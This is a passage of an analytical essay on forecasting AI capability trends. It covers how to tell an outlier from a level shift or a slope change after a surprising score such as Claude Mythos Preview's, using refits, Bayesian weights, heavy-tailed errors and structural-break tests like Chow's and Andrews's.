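Knowing why a model is ahead of the trend helps with forecasting because some causes will also improve later models. The Great Eastern, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. According to Grace, it was apparently built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. Its owners never filled the holds, and some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The superconductor of 1987 belonged to a new family of materials that other laboratories could search, and the record temperature for superconductivity rose from about 30 K in 1986 to about 125 K in 1988.

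In AI, an unusually large training run is more like the ship. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* argued that a jump in spending differs from a technological one because forecasters can estimate budgets and work out their effect. The commenter's example was a secret trillion-dollar project, about 10,000 times as expensive as the largest AI projects of the time. At the rate training computation was then growing, it would have been slightly less than four years ahead.

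The same reasoning works for smaller runs. Suppose that training computation grows by a factor g each year and accounts for a share s of all progress. A run with k times the usual computation then puts a model ahead by

12 · s · log k ÷ log g months

If training compute grows fourfold a year and accounts for half of progress, a training run four times the usual size puts a model six months ahead of the trend. The next model doesn't gain another six months unless its developer makes a second large jump in spending. If budgets keep growing from the new level, the lead persists as a level shift. If budgets return to their old path, the large run has only brought later progress forward, and the frontier will advance slowly until the old trend catches up.

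A new training method can speed up progress over several model generations, because developers can improve it and use more of it in each one. Reasoning training is an example. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models is still straight after 21 months, so the faster rate was not a brief burst. That rate may still fall once the compute used for reinforcement learning can no longer grow faster than the compute used for everything else.

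AI systems that help with AI research could also sustain a faster rate, since better models should give more help. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

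This may be a second break, but it is less well documented than the first. It concerns a single developer that had been catching up with its rivals, and it depends partly on unreleased models. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress. Outsiders can't fully check the work because Anthropic redacted it heavily. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder defending the redactions.

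People can find a plausible cause for almost any surprising score once they have seen it. A cause deserves more weight if evidence other than the score supports it, such as a published training method or a known budget, and if other developers can use it.

### A rough prior

About 20 models have set an overall record on the ECI since GPT-4. There is one clear break among them, a rate of 5%. If METR's finding is a second break, the rate is 10%. The sample is so small that one break in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 1% to more than 20%.

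The forecaster also has to allow for false alarms, because an on-trend model has a 5% chance of landing above a 90% prediction interval. A break may not show at once, as with o1-mini. If half of all breaks put their first model above the interval, and 5% of record-setting models start a break, then 1,000 such models should include 25 visible breaks and 48 false alarms. A model above the interval would then have a 34% chance of marking a break. If 10% start a break, there should be 50 visible breaks and 45 false alarms, and the chance is 53%.

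A reasonable guess is that between a third and two-thirds of breaks are slope changes rather than level shifts, if a break with both counts as a slope change. In AI Impacts' cases, the share of jumps that brought a new rate of progress could be anywhere from a sixth to well over half. The one clear case in AI had both a jump and a new rate.

| Reading of a model above the 90% interval | Rough prior | Possible starting point |
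|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 45–65% | 60% |
| Level shift | 10–35% | 20% |
| Slope change | 10–35% | 20% |

These numbers are weakly supported. They rest mainly on a single break, a guess about how often breaks are visible immediately, and historical cases that AI Impacts chose because they looked abrupt. One more confirmed break would change them a lot. They also apply to a broad index with sound scores. The share of outliers should be higher on a new or narrow benchmark, where tests are more often faulty and a single strength affects the score more. Evidence of a new training method that others can copy should raise the probability of a slope change, while evidence of an unusually large training run should raise the probability of a level shift or an outlier.

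## How far should one result move a forecast?

Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 AECI points above a line through eight other models that rises 13.6 points a year. A commenter quotes these figures from Anthropic under *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the model. At the old rate, 5.8 points is about five months of progress, one month more than Todd read off Anthropic's earlier chart.

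Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the frontier will score 20 points above the line's value on the ninth model's release date. Before the ninth score arrived, the answer was 20 ÷ 13.6 years, or 17.6 months, after that date.

### Refitting the line

The simplest response is to add the new model to the other eight and fit the line again. How far the line moves depends on the new model's leverage, which is the amount by which the line's value at a model's date rises when that model's own score rises by one point. For a straight line it is

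h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where n is the number of models including the new one, x is the model's date and x̄ the average date. Scores don't appear in the formula, so a forecaster can work out a model's leverage before anyone has tested it.

If the nine models came out one quarter apart, the newest is four quarters from the average release date, and the squared distances from that date add up to 60. The newest model's leverage is then 1/9 + 16/60, or about 0.38, compared with only 0.11 for the model in the middle. The fitted line turns around its middle, so the models at either end influence it most.

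When the new model scores e points above the old line, refitting changes the line as follows:

rise at the newest date = h · e = 0.38 · 5.8 ≈ 2.2 points

change in slope = e · (x − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = 5.8 · 4/60 ≈ 0.39 points a quarter

The slope therefore rises about 11%, from 13.6 to 15.1 points a year. The refitted line reaches the threshold in 14.1 months, three and a half months sooner than the old one.

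Refitting also lowers the line at the oldest model's date by 0.9 points. Taken literally, this means that a score from April 2026 is evidence that a model from two years earlier was weaker than previously thought. Because the fit assumes that one straight line has held throughout, it can only accommodate the new score by changing the line at earlier dates too.

With fewer models, each has more leverage. For n evenly spaced models, the newest has a leverage of (4n − 2) / (n(n + 1)). The table shows what happens when the forecaster fits only the most recent models, assuming the older ones lie exactly on the old line.

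| Models in the fit | Leverage of the newest | Rise at the newest date | New slope, points a year | Wait for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.38 | 2.2 | 15.1 | 14.1 months |
| 5 | 0.60 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 10.9 months |
| 3 | 0.83 | 4.8 | 25.2 | 7.2 months |
| 2 | 1.00 | 5.8 | 36.8 | 4.6 months |

A line through two models passes through both, so the newest has a leverage of 1 and its whole error carries into the forecast. This can be worse when the two releases are close together. Mythos Preview came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and when Anthropic let its trend change at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a slope ratio of 4.28. At that rate, the threshold is two and a half months away. When Anthropic let the trend change one model earlier, at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86.

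People do calculate trends from just two models. In the comments on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one reader converted scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified into time horizons, getting 6 hours for Opus 4.6's 80.8% and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview's 93.9%. A second reader divided the 61 days between the two models by the number of doublings and got a doubling time of 24 days, compared with METR's 4.3 months. The first reader had already warned that the converted horizons "could really be anything", because nobody knew the highest score the benchmark allows.

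*Over eight months of progress in two* works through a similar projection. It assumes a speed-up of about three, roughly the middle of Anthropic's two ratios, and supposes that time horizons double every month from then on. By the end of 2026, AI models would complete tasks that take a person more than five working years. The essay presents this as a hypothetical that its author does not consider likely, and concludes that Mythos Preview is probably an outlier. But the projection depends mostly on a single score, and the full refit, which gives that score a leverage of 0.38, raises the slope by a ninth.

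### Why the reading matters more

The refit treats the new score as ordinary scatter around a single trend line whose earlier estimate was slightly wrong. None of the three readings from the first section is consistent with that. If the model is an outlier, the line should not have moved. If progress has jumped, the line should pass through the new score, which is 3.6 points above the refitted line.

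Each reading gives its own wait for the threshold:

outlier: 20 / 13.6 years = 17.6 months

level shift: (20 − 5.8) / 13.6 years = 12.5 months

slope change: (20 − 5.8) / (13.6 · 1.86) years = 6.7 months

The slope change here keeps the 5.8-point lead and raises growth to 1.86 times the old rate. The first and last dates are eleven months apart, about three times as far as the refit moved the forecast.

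The level shift brings the date forward by 5.1 months however distant the threshold is, unless the new model has already passed it. The effect of the slope change grows with distance. For a threshold 60 points above the old line, the wait is 53 months on the old trend, 48 with the level shift and 26 with the slope change. The new rate therefore matters for a forecast of 2030, but a forecast of the next year depends mainly on whether the jump lasts.

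The rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for the slope ratio of the 2024 break ran from 1.3 to 3.1. The third wait would be 9.6 months at a ratio of 1.3 or 4.0 months at 3.1, instead of 6.7.

A forecaster who can't tell which reading is right can weight them. With 50% on the outlier, 35% on the level shift and 15% on the slope change, the average wait is

0.50 · 17.6 + 0.35 · 12.5 + 0.15 · 6.7 ≈ 14.2 months

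These weights are illustrative, and so are the others in the next table.

| Outlier | Level shift | Slope change | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 16.3 months |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 14.4 months |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 14.2 months |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 13.6 months |
| 45% | 20% | 35% | 12.8 months |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 11.2 months |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from the outlier to the slope change brings the average date forward by about a month. Moving them to the level shift instead brings it forward by half a month. So forecasters who disagree moderately about the weights will still have similar averages, and only quite large changes in the weights will move the average by three months.

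The average of 14.2 months almost equals the refit's 14.1, but only because of the weights chosen. It also hides the differences between the readings, which a refit can't express. None of the readings gives a forecast of 14 months. With these weights, there is a 15% chance that the frontier takes about seven months to reach the threshold, a 35% chance that it takes about a year and a 50% chance that it takes about a year and a half, each with ordinary scatter around it. Someone preparing for the threshold needs these three estimates and their probabilities more than the average.

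The result also depends slightly on what the forecaster averages. Averaging the three forecast scores at each date and finding when that average reaches the threshold gives 13.4 months, compared with 14.2 from averaging the three waits. The two differ because the fast reading raises the average score more and more over time but can shorten the average wait only so far. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so forecasters should state which one they used.

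### Where the weights come from

Bayes' rule turns prior probabilities into new ones once a score is in. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the three readings and e is the gap, then

P(Rᵢ | e) = P(Rᵢ) · p(e | Rᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Rⱼ) · p(e | Rⱼ)

The first factor, P(Rᵢ), is the probability of the reading before the score was known. The second, p(e | Rᵢ), is the likelihood, or how probable a gap that size is if the reading is right. The sum in the denominator makes the three results add up to 100%.

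The starting probabilities suggested in the previous section (60%, 20% and 20%) are for a model already known to have landed above the 90% prediction interval. Multiplying them by the likelihood of landing there would count the same evidence twice, so the calculation has to start with probabilities for a model that nobody has tested yet.

Suppose that 5% of record-setting models start a break, the lower of the two rates that the ECI's history suggested, and that half of those breaks are level shifts and half are slope changes. The priors are then 95% for no lasting change, 2.5% for a level shift and 2.5% for a slope change. Most models that bring no lasting change land near the trend line, and only those that don't are outliers.

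Next come the likelihoods. For a break, suppose that any gap between 0 and 12 points is equally probable, so that the chance of a gap within half a point of 5.8 is 1/12, or 0.083. For a model without a lasting change, the gap comes from scatter. If scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as record-setters do around Epoch's line, the prediction error for the ninth model has a standard deviation of

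1.2 / √(1 − h) = 1.2 / √0.62 ≈ 1.5 points

This is the prediction-interval formula from the first section, written in terms of leverage. A gap of 5.8 points is 3.8 of these standard deviations. The scatter is estimated from eight models, so the right curve is Student's t-distribution with six degrees of freedom, which gives this gap a likelihood of 0.0034.

| Reading | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | New probability |
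|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 0.95 | 0.0034 | 0.0032 | 44% |
| Level shift | 0.025 | 0.083 | 0.0021 | 28% |
| Slope change | 0.025 | 0.083 | 0.0021 | 28% |

A break has gone from a 1-in-20 possibility to slightly better than even, and the average wait is 13.1 months.

This calculation depends on two guesses about trend breaks, how often they happen and how large they can be. If 10% of record-setting models start a break, the probability that the result is an outlier drops to 27%. If a break could produce a gap of up to 24 points instead of 12, that probability rises to 61%, because spreading a break's probability over more possible gaps leaves less for each one. A forecaster who says that a trend has broken, or that it hasn't, is implicitly making both guesses, even without using the formula.

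### One score can't tell a jump from a faster rate

The level shift and the slope change have the same likelihood in the table because they make the same prediction about the ninth model's score. If both begin with a jump on the day the model comes out, a faster rate has had no time to raise its score. Their predictions differ only for later models. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both priors by the same number, and the ratio between their probabilities does not change.

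The illustrative weights of 35% and 15% therefore can't come from the score. They reflect a prior belief that level shifts are more than twice as common as slope changes, which puts slope changes slightly below the range of one-third to two-thirds suggested in the previous section.

The slope may also have changed earlier, without any jump. If the rate rose by a factor of 1.86 at Opus 4.5, four and a half months before Mythos Preview, the extra growth would have put Mythos Preview 4.3 points above the old line. Ordinary scatter could explain the remaining 1.5 points, which is one standard deviation of the prediction error. This explanation fits the score about as well as a jump does. If it is right, Opus 4.6 would already have been about 2.3 points above the old line in February, but a gap of that size is also hard to distinguish from scatter.

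Medical monitoring provides a worked example with many more data points. Harrison and Stevens proposed a forecasting method that has a separate model for changes in level, changes in slope and passing disturbances, and updates the probability of each with every new observation. Oakley (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models*, applied a later version to the hourly urine output of patients just after heart surgery, where a sustained fall can be a sign of kidney failure. In his illustration, an ordinary hour has a prior probability of 117/120, and an outlier, a change of level and a change of slope have 1/120 each. He did not estimate these numbers from data.

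One patient's output was steady at about 0.35 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, then jumped to 1.10 in hour 25. The forecast for the next hour had three peaks, at about 0.35 if the reading was an outlier, 1.1 if the level had changed and 3.0 if the slope had changed. The method favoured the outlier explanation, and the next reading was 0.35. When the output jumped again in hour 71, the method again favoured the outlier explanation, but this time the output stayed high.

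The method worked correctly in hour 71. The jump looked like the one in hour 25, and the evidence that distinguished them only became available an hour later. The weights a forecaster computes on the day of a release are also probabilities, assigned before such evidence exists. Of the results given a 44% probability of being outliers, about 44% should turn out to be outliers.

Oakley's three peaks also show why the average can be a poor summary. After the jump in hour 25, the ordinary model put the patient's level between the old value and the new one, because, like a refit, it has to treat the reading as normal scatter. Neither an outlier nor a change in level would put the patient's level there.

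### How large can an error be?

The likelihood of the outlier reading depends on how often large errors occur, and that frequency is the least certain part of the calculation. Three assumptions about scatter give very different results for the same 5.8-point gap and priors.

| Scatter around the line | Likelihood | Outlier | Level shift | Slope change | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known spread | 0.0002 | 4% | 48% | 48% | 10.0 months |
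| t, six degrees of freedom | 0.0034 | 44% | 28% | 28% | 13.1 months |
| t, three degrees of freedom | 0.0071 | 62% | 19% | 19% | 14.6 months |

The three curves look similar near the line but differ in their tails, the probability they give to large errors. Under the normal distribution, an error at least 3.8 standard deviations above the line should happen about once in 14,000 models, so almost any alternative explains the score better. Under the t-distribution with six degrees of freedom, it should happen about once in 200.

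The first row is wrong even if every test is sound, because eight models aren't enough to know the spread exactly. The third row allows for that uncertainty and also for occasional scores that are badly wrong, which earlier sections give plenty of reason to expect. The choice between them changes the average wait by more than the refit did. Eight models can't show which is right, because they will usually include none of the rare events that make up a tail.

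Tails also determine how an estimate responds as a surprise grows. With normal errors, and a normal distribution for the line's value at the new date, the update is

new estimate = old estimate + A · e, where A = R / (R + V)

R is the variance of the line's value, V is the variance of a single score around the line, and the factor A is called the gain. With eight evenly spaced older models, R is 0.61 times V, so the gain is 0.61/1.61, or 0.38. This is the same as the leverage, so an ordinary refit gives the Bayesian answer for someone who assumes normal errors and no break in the trend.

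The gain doesn't depend on e, so doubling the surprise doubles the movement, even when the surprise is so large that a mistake is the obvious explanation. The Kalman filter, a standard method in engineering and economics, applies the same update to each new observation, and Guttman and Peña criticize it in *Robust Kalman Filtering and Its Applications* for being sensitive to extreme values.

Heavy-tailed errors change this. If scores follow a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom and scale s, a score r points from the line gets a weight in the fit of

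w = (ν + 1) / (ν + (r/s)²)

With ν = 3, a score's weight is 1 at one s from the line, 1/7 at five s and about 1/26 at ten s. Its pull on the line is the weight times the distance, so the pull first grows with distance and then shrinks towards zero. The next table compares how far the end of the line rises under the two assumptions, with s = 1.2 and the older models' evidence about the line kept as a normal distribution.

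| Gap of the new model | Rise with normal errors | Rise with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5.8 points | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 points | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| 20 points | 7.6 | 0.2 |

The choice of assumption hardly matters for small gaps. At 5.8 points, assuming heavy tails shortens the wait for the threshold by one month instead of three and a half. At 20 points, the score has almost no effect on the forecast under that assumption.

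De Finetti described this behaviour in 1961 for a single observation. In 1973 Dawid proved conditions under which an estimate of location eventually rejects an outlier as the outlier moves further away, and in 1979 O'Hagan gave conditions that are easier to check. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review the proofs that followed. They caution that the results do not begin to cover statistical models as complex as those in routine practical use. A capability index fitted jointly to hundreds of AI models and dozens of benchmarks is surely that complex. The theory explains why a wild score might leave a forecast unchanged, but a forecaster still has to calculate whether it does in a particular statistical model.

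### When discounting is a mistake

The heavy-tailed line in the last table allows only for bad scores. It can't represent a break, so it attributes any large gap to error. If breaks are also possible, the same heavy tails can lead to the opposite conclusion. With three degrees of freedom and the priors used above, the probability of an outlier is 62% for a gap of 5.8 points but only 19% for a gap of 10. This is because errors of 10 points are rare even under a heavy-tailed distribution, while a break was assumed to produce gaps of that size as easily as smaller ones.

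Beyond 12 points, the probability that the score is an outlier jumps to 100% because the calculation ruled out larger breaks in advance. The treatment of extreme scores therefore depends on whether the forecaster gave the heavier tail to errors or to breaks. If the forecaster tightly limits the size of breaks but not of errors, the most dramatic advance will always look like a mistake. A hard upper limit on breaks is also hard to defend, because AI Impacts found jumps equal to a century of progress at the previous rate.

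In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, Box (1979) argued that statisticians were wrong to concentrate on ad hoc methods that protect an estimate from outliers. He thought they should keep the classical methods and apply them to more realistic statistical models, which would also account for problems such as dependence between successive observations. For example, when several AI models in a row land well above the trend line, forecasters who assess each score separately can discount every one of them, even though repeated errors in the same direction are a sign that the line is wrong.

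Discounting also makes less sense after someone has checked the score. Heavy tails allow for a badly wrong result, and a retest on fresh tasks can rule out most of that possibility. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index is a partial check, because it makes it hard to attribute the model's whole lead on Anthropic's index to a fault in that index. A real lead can still be an outlier, so after a check the forecaster should narrow the distribution for measurement error but keep a fair probability that the lead won't last.

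The old trend line can also be unreliable. When two sources of evidence conflict strongly, the estimate follows the one with the lighter tail, so a forecaster who gives the prior the heavier tail will get an estimate that follows the new data. Cook, Fúquene and Pericchi, in *A case for robust Bayesian priors with applications to clinical trials*, did this for a large trial in Venezuela, with prior information from an earlier trial in Finland. They wanted the Finnish results to count only if those results agreed with the Venezuelan ones, and they argue that this makes prior information easier for regulators and researchers to accept. Gagnon (2021) examines how well the same approach works in regression, the kind of model behind a trend line.

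A trend through eight models from one company, with a window that someone chose, looks rather like the Finnish trial, in that it is good evidence about a somewhat different situation. If the new score comes from hundreds of benchmarks and a retest has confirmed it, it is reasonable to give the heavy tail to the trend line, and the estimate of current capability should move most of the way to the new score. If the line has a long record of good forecasts and the score comes from a handful of tasks near a test's ceiling, the score should get the heavy tail instead.

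Accepting the score establishes only the current level of capability. The five months may still disappear with the next model, and the three-way calculation gives the probability of that. Even a forecaster who discounts the score should revise the old forecast. Oakley's monitoring method gives a wild reading little weight but also widens its uncertainty about the level and the slope, so that it can adjust quickly if the next readings confirm a change. For the threshold in this example, that means leaving the central estimate near 17.6 months but assigning a good deal more probability to dates within the first year.

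## How many later releases does it take to recognise a new trend?

A forecaster can't tell from one score whether a trend has shifted in level or changed slope, so they need more models to estimate the new rate. Economists have tested for such changes for decades, but mostly in series with many more observations than the dozen or two that a capability trend may have. In a capability trend, the change that matters is also usually at the very end of the series.

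### One line or two

The standard starting point is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. It compares two descriptions of the same data:

1. Fit one straight line to all n models and add up the squared residuals. Call the total S₀.
2. Pick a breakpoint, fit separate lines to the models before and after it, and call their totals S₁ and S₂.
3. Calculate F = ((S₀ − S₁ − S₂) / 2) / ((S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)).

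Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a smaller total error doesn't by itself show that the trend changed. The numerator of F is the reduction in error divided by two, because the second line adds two adjustable numbers, an intercept and a slope. The denominator is the remaining error divided by the number of observations minus four, because two lines have four adjustable numbers in total. If the trend didn't change, F should be around 1. A high F means that the second line removed much more error than two extra numbers normally would.

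Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used this test on a measure of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. Their compute multiplier compares a model with the best human expert on each task. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much computing to reach the same result. They fitted a trend to the logarithms of the multipliers of 17 frontier models. If the total variation is 100, a single line left 18 units of squared error, and two lines with a break at GPT-5.2 in December 2025 left 4. With these rounded figures,

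F = ((18 − 4) / 2) / (4 / 13) ≈ 23

and the published value is 26.5. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it.

F measures only how much the second line improves the fit. A jump with no change of rate can produce a high value, and so can a slowdown. Two straight lines also fit a gradually bending trend better than one does, even though the trend has no breakpoint. Someone who gets a high F still has to look at the two fitted lines to see what changed.

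### The cost of searching for a breakpoint

If the forecaster chose the breakpoint before seeing the scores, the ordinary F-distribution gives the chance of a false alarm. For 17 models, the chance of a value of at least f when nothing has changed is

(1 + 2f/13)^(−6.5)

This falls to 5% at f = 3.8, the ordinary critical value.

Forecasters rarely know the date of a trend change in advance. They try many breakpoints and report the best one, which raises the chance of a false positive, just as checking many measures does. With at least three models on each side, 17 models allow 12 breakpoints. If the 12 tests were independent, at least one would exceed the 5% threshold of 3.8 by chance 46% of the time. The tests overlap heavily, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

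Jaffe and Sherburn's other measure, the performance multiplier, compares final results and ignores the computing a model used to reach them. Its largest F was 7.2, also at GPT-5.2. If they had named that date beforehand, the formula above would give a false-alarm probability of 0.8%. But after allowing for the search, they got 12% and kept a single trend line.

To allow for this, they built 3,000 artificial series by adding resampled residuals to the single line, so that none contained a real break, and searched each one for its best breakpoint. The false-alarm probability is the share of artificial series whose largest F-statistic was at least as high as that of the real series. For the compute multiplier, it was below 0.1%.

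The older solution uses mathematics instead of simulation. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, Andrews (1993) derived the distribution of the largest test statistic over all permitted break dates. This distribution differs from the usual one because the break date is meaningful only if there is a break. His higher critical values depend on how many parameters may change and how much of the series the search leaves out at each end. In a later correction to his table, Andrews (2003) calls 15% at each end the common choice. For 17 models, that is 2.6, so there must be at least three models on each side of the break.

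Andrews's values are for long series. In *Testing Parameter Stability*, O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) found that these values perform poorly when the noise is uneven or the explanatory variables change slowly and persistently. Uneven noise is normal in AI data, since METR's newest estimates are much less certain than its older ones. O'Reilly and Whelan propose a wild bootstrap, which creates artificial series by keeping each residual at its own date but multiplying it by a random number, for example 1 or −1. The largest errors therefore stay where they are in the real series. That would suit time horizons better than a resampling method that moves the large recent errors to earlier dates.

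In 1998, Bai and Perron extended the search to several breaks. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes their strategy as the most widely used for this kind of model. It has three tests. The first compares no breaks with a fixed number, the second compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, and the third checks whether one more break improves on those already found. Each uses the largest F over all permitted sets of dates. When breaks are added one at a time, each step relies on the result of the step before, so an early mistake carries over.

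Allowing for several breaks helps when a change is temporary. If progress speeds up for a year and then returns to its old rate, a test for a single break may miss the fast year because the early and late parts look alike. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) therefore calls tests with an unknown number of breaks arguably the most useful for establishing whether anything changed. But AI forecasters rarely have enough data to use more than one or two breaks. Splitting the roughly 20 ECI records since GPT-4 among three trend lines would leave only about seven models per line.

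### Outliers and level shifts

One bad score near the end of a series can make a Chow test signal a new trend when there is none. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, proposed a method that classifies disturbances while it estimates the normal behaviour of the series. It does both at once because an outlying score pulls the fitted line towards itself, which makes its own residual smaller.

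The method has a template for each of four types of disturbance. An additive outlier affects one observation, a level shift affects that observation and all later ones equally, and a temporary change shrinks by a constant factor with each later observation. An innovational outlier affects later observations through the series' dependence on its own past values. If models scatter independently around a trend line, there is no such dependence, and an innovational outlier is the same as an additive one.

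According to IMSL's *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, the manual for a software library that includes the method, the program uses least squares to estimate the size of each possible disturbance. It divides each size by its standard error and finds the largest result across all dates and types of disturbance. If that result is large enough, the program removes the disturbance and searches again. It then estimates all the disturbances and the normal behaviour together.

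The table applies these templates to Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 AECI points, assuming later models arrive every two months. The temporary change shrinks to 70% of its previous size with each later model, a common choice. The last row shows a jump followed by growth at twice the old rate of 13.6 points a year, which is not one of Chen and Liu's types.

| Disturbance | Mythos Preview | Next model | Two models later | Three models later |
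|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | +5.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary change | +5.8 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
| Level shift | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| Jump and doubled rate | +5.8 | +8.1 | +10.3 | +12.6 |

All the rows start with the same number, so the method can't classify a disturbance at the last observation. One more model would usually identify an additive outlier, because 0 is far from the other values relative to a typical scatter of 1.2 points. It would do little to distinguish a temporary change from a level shift, because the two differ by only 1.7 points at that stage.

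The method also has no template for a change in slope, so if the rate of progress has changed, it can only represent the growing gap as several level shifts in a row. A forecaster who uses the method on AI trends should add a slope template, or treat repeated level shifts in the same direction as a sign that the slope has changed.

### A simulated doubling

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses its capability index to test how soon a forecaster could notice faster progress. Ho and colleagues simulated a world in which the rate of progress suddenly doubles in 2027. They generated benchmark scores, estimated the models' capabilities from those scores, and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, letting the fit determine the date of the bend. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded a threshold. In their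 example, this happened about three months after progress sped up.

The example has 600 models released at random times between 2020 and 2030, or about 60 a year. That is close to the pace in the real data, which had 179 models, nearly all from 2023 or later. Each model takes a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks. The models' capabilities scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, about a month of progress at the estimated rate of 0.55 units a year. On the ECI's scale this is 1.2 points, the same as the scatter of real record-setters around Epoch AI's line.

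Each of these assumptions is realistic, but together they produce too many records. By a rough calculation, about a quarter of the simulated models would beat every earlier one, or about 15 records a year. The real ECI has had about seven a year. Three simulated months therefore contain roughly twice as many useful observations as three real months.

At the normal noise level, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times the normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

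Fast detection came with many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method never missed it, only 23% of alarms would be real at the average false-alarm rate, and 44% at the lowest rate.

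Ho and colleagues call the method fairly ad hoc and recommend it as a prompt for further investigation. On the real data, it placed a bend in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. It therefore missed the one well-documented acceleration in AI, even though it often raised false alarms when there was no acceleration. Setting the threshold equal to the acceleration one hopes to find is a poor choice, because noise will push the estimated ratio below it about half the time.

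### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic adopted a version of this method for its own models in April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, explains that the company wanted a way to rule out AI-driven acceleration. The method can do this because AI can't have sped up progress if overall progress has not sped up.

Anthropic takes each model's highest AECI score across its settings and keeps only the models that set a company record. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits a line on each side and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

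That range shows how the ratio changes when the breakpoint moves. It is not a confidence interval, because all three ratios use the same final score and the range doesn't account for error in that score. If Mythos Preview's score were two points too high, correcting it would lower the ratio from 4.3 to about 3.5 with a break at Claude Opus 4.6, and from 1.86 to between 1.5 and 1.6 with a break at Claude Opus 4.5.

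The ratio of 4.3 comes from a late segment with only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the late line fits perfectly whatever their scores are. In the Chow test, S₂ would be zero, and the test would estimate normal scatter from the older models alone. It could show that the two scores don't fit the old line, but it couldn't show whether progress after Opus 4.6 followed a new one, because a single jump of nine points and steady growth of nine points over two months give the same two scores. Two-model segments also produce high ratios in ordinary times, as the steps between record-setters on Epoch AI's line showed.

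In one of its two kinds of checks, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models and recalculated the slope ratio, which it found relatively stable. Such tests can show that an acceleration depends on, say, a few coding benchmarks. They can't show whether the next model will keep the lead or make up for benchmarks that don't exist. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score unusually uncertain. Anthropic considered its choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

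Anthropic's other check was a walk-forward analysis, which recalculated the whole index as of each earlier release date using only the data available then. This tests whether every new model looks like a break on the day it comes out, which is the most important question about a late segment of two models. If earlier models had also looked like breaks and the trend had then continued as before, Mythos Preview's ratio would mean little.

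Anthropic describes the purpose of the walk-forward analysis but gives no figures from it. Even with figures, a short history would limit what the analysis could show. If the method were tested on five earlier releases and flagged none as a break, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, because a method with that rate raises no false alarms in five releases 5% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the slope had changed but added, "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models."

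### Waiting for three models

TasteVal's search can't place a break at a model such as Mythos Preview until at least two more models are released. This rule prevents the search from fitting a new trend perfectly to only two models, and it makes the result less dependent on the newest score. When Jaffe and Sherburn dropped the two newest models, the break still passed their 5% test in 82% of resampled data sets. In April 2026, the same check on Anthropic's line would have removed every model after Opus 4.5 and most of the evidence for an acceleration.

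The rule risks reporting a real change late, but three models may also be too few. In TasteVal's data, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both had a compute multiplier of 0.12. The next three models in the trend were GPT-5.2 at 0.28, Opus 4.6 at 0.40 and GPT-5.4 at 0.21. A forecaster with these scores in March 2026 could have suspected a jump, but a line through the three new scores would have sloped downwards. The faster rate became visible only with later models. Ten models had followed GPT-5.2 by the time Jaffe and Sherburn published their result.

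Even then, the date of the break was uncertain. It fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of resampled data sets and at GPT-5.4 in 20%. Choosing the date separately for each data set gave a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the new doubling time. Fixing it at GPT-5.2 narrowed the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, but this leaves out the uncertainty about the date.

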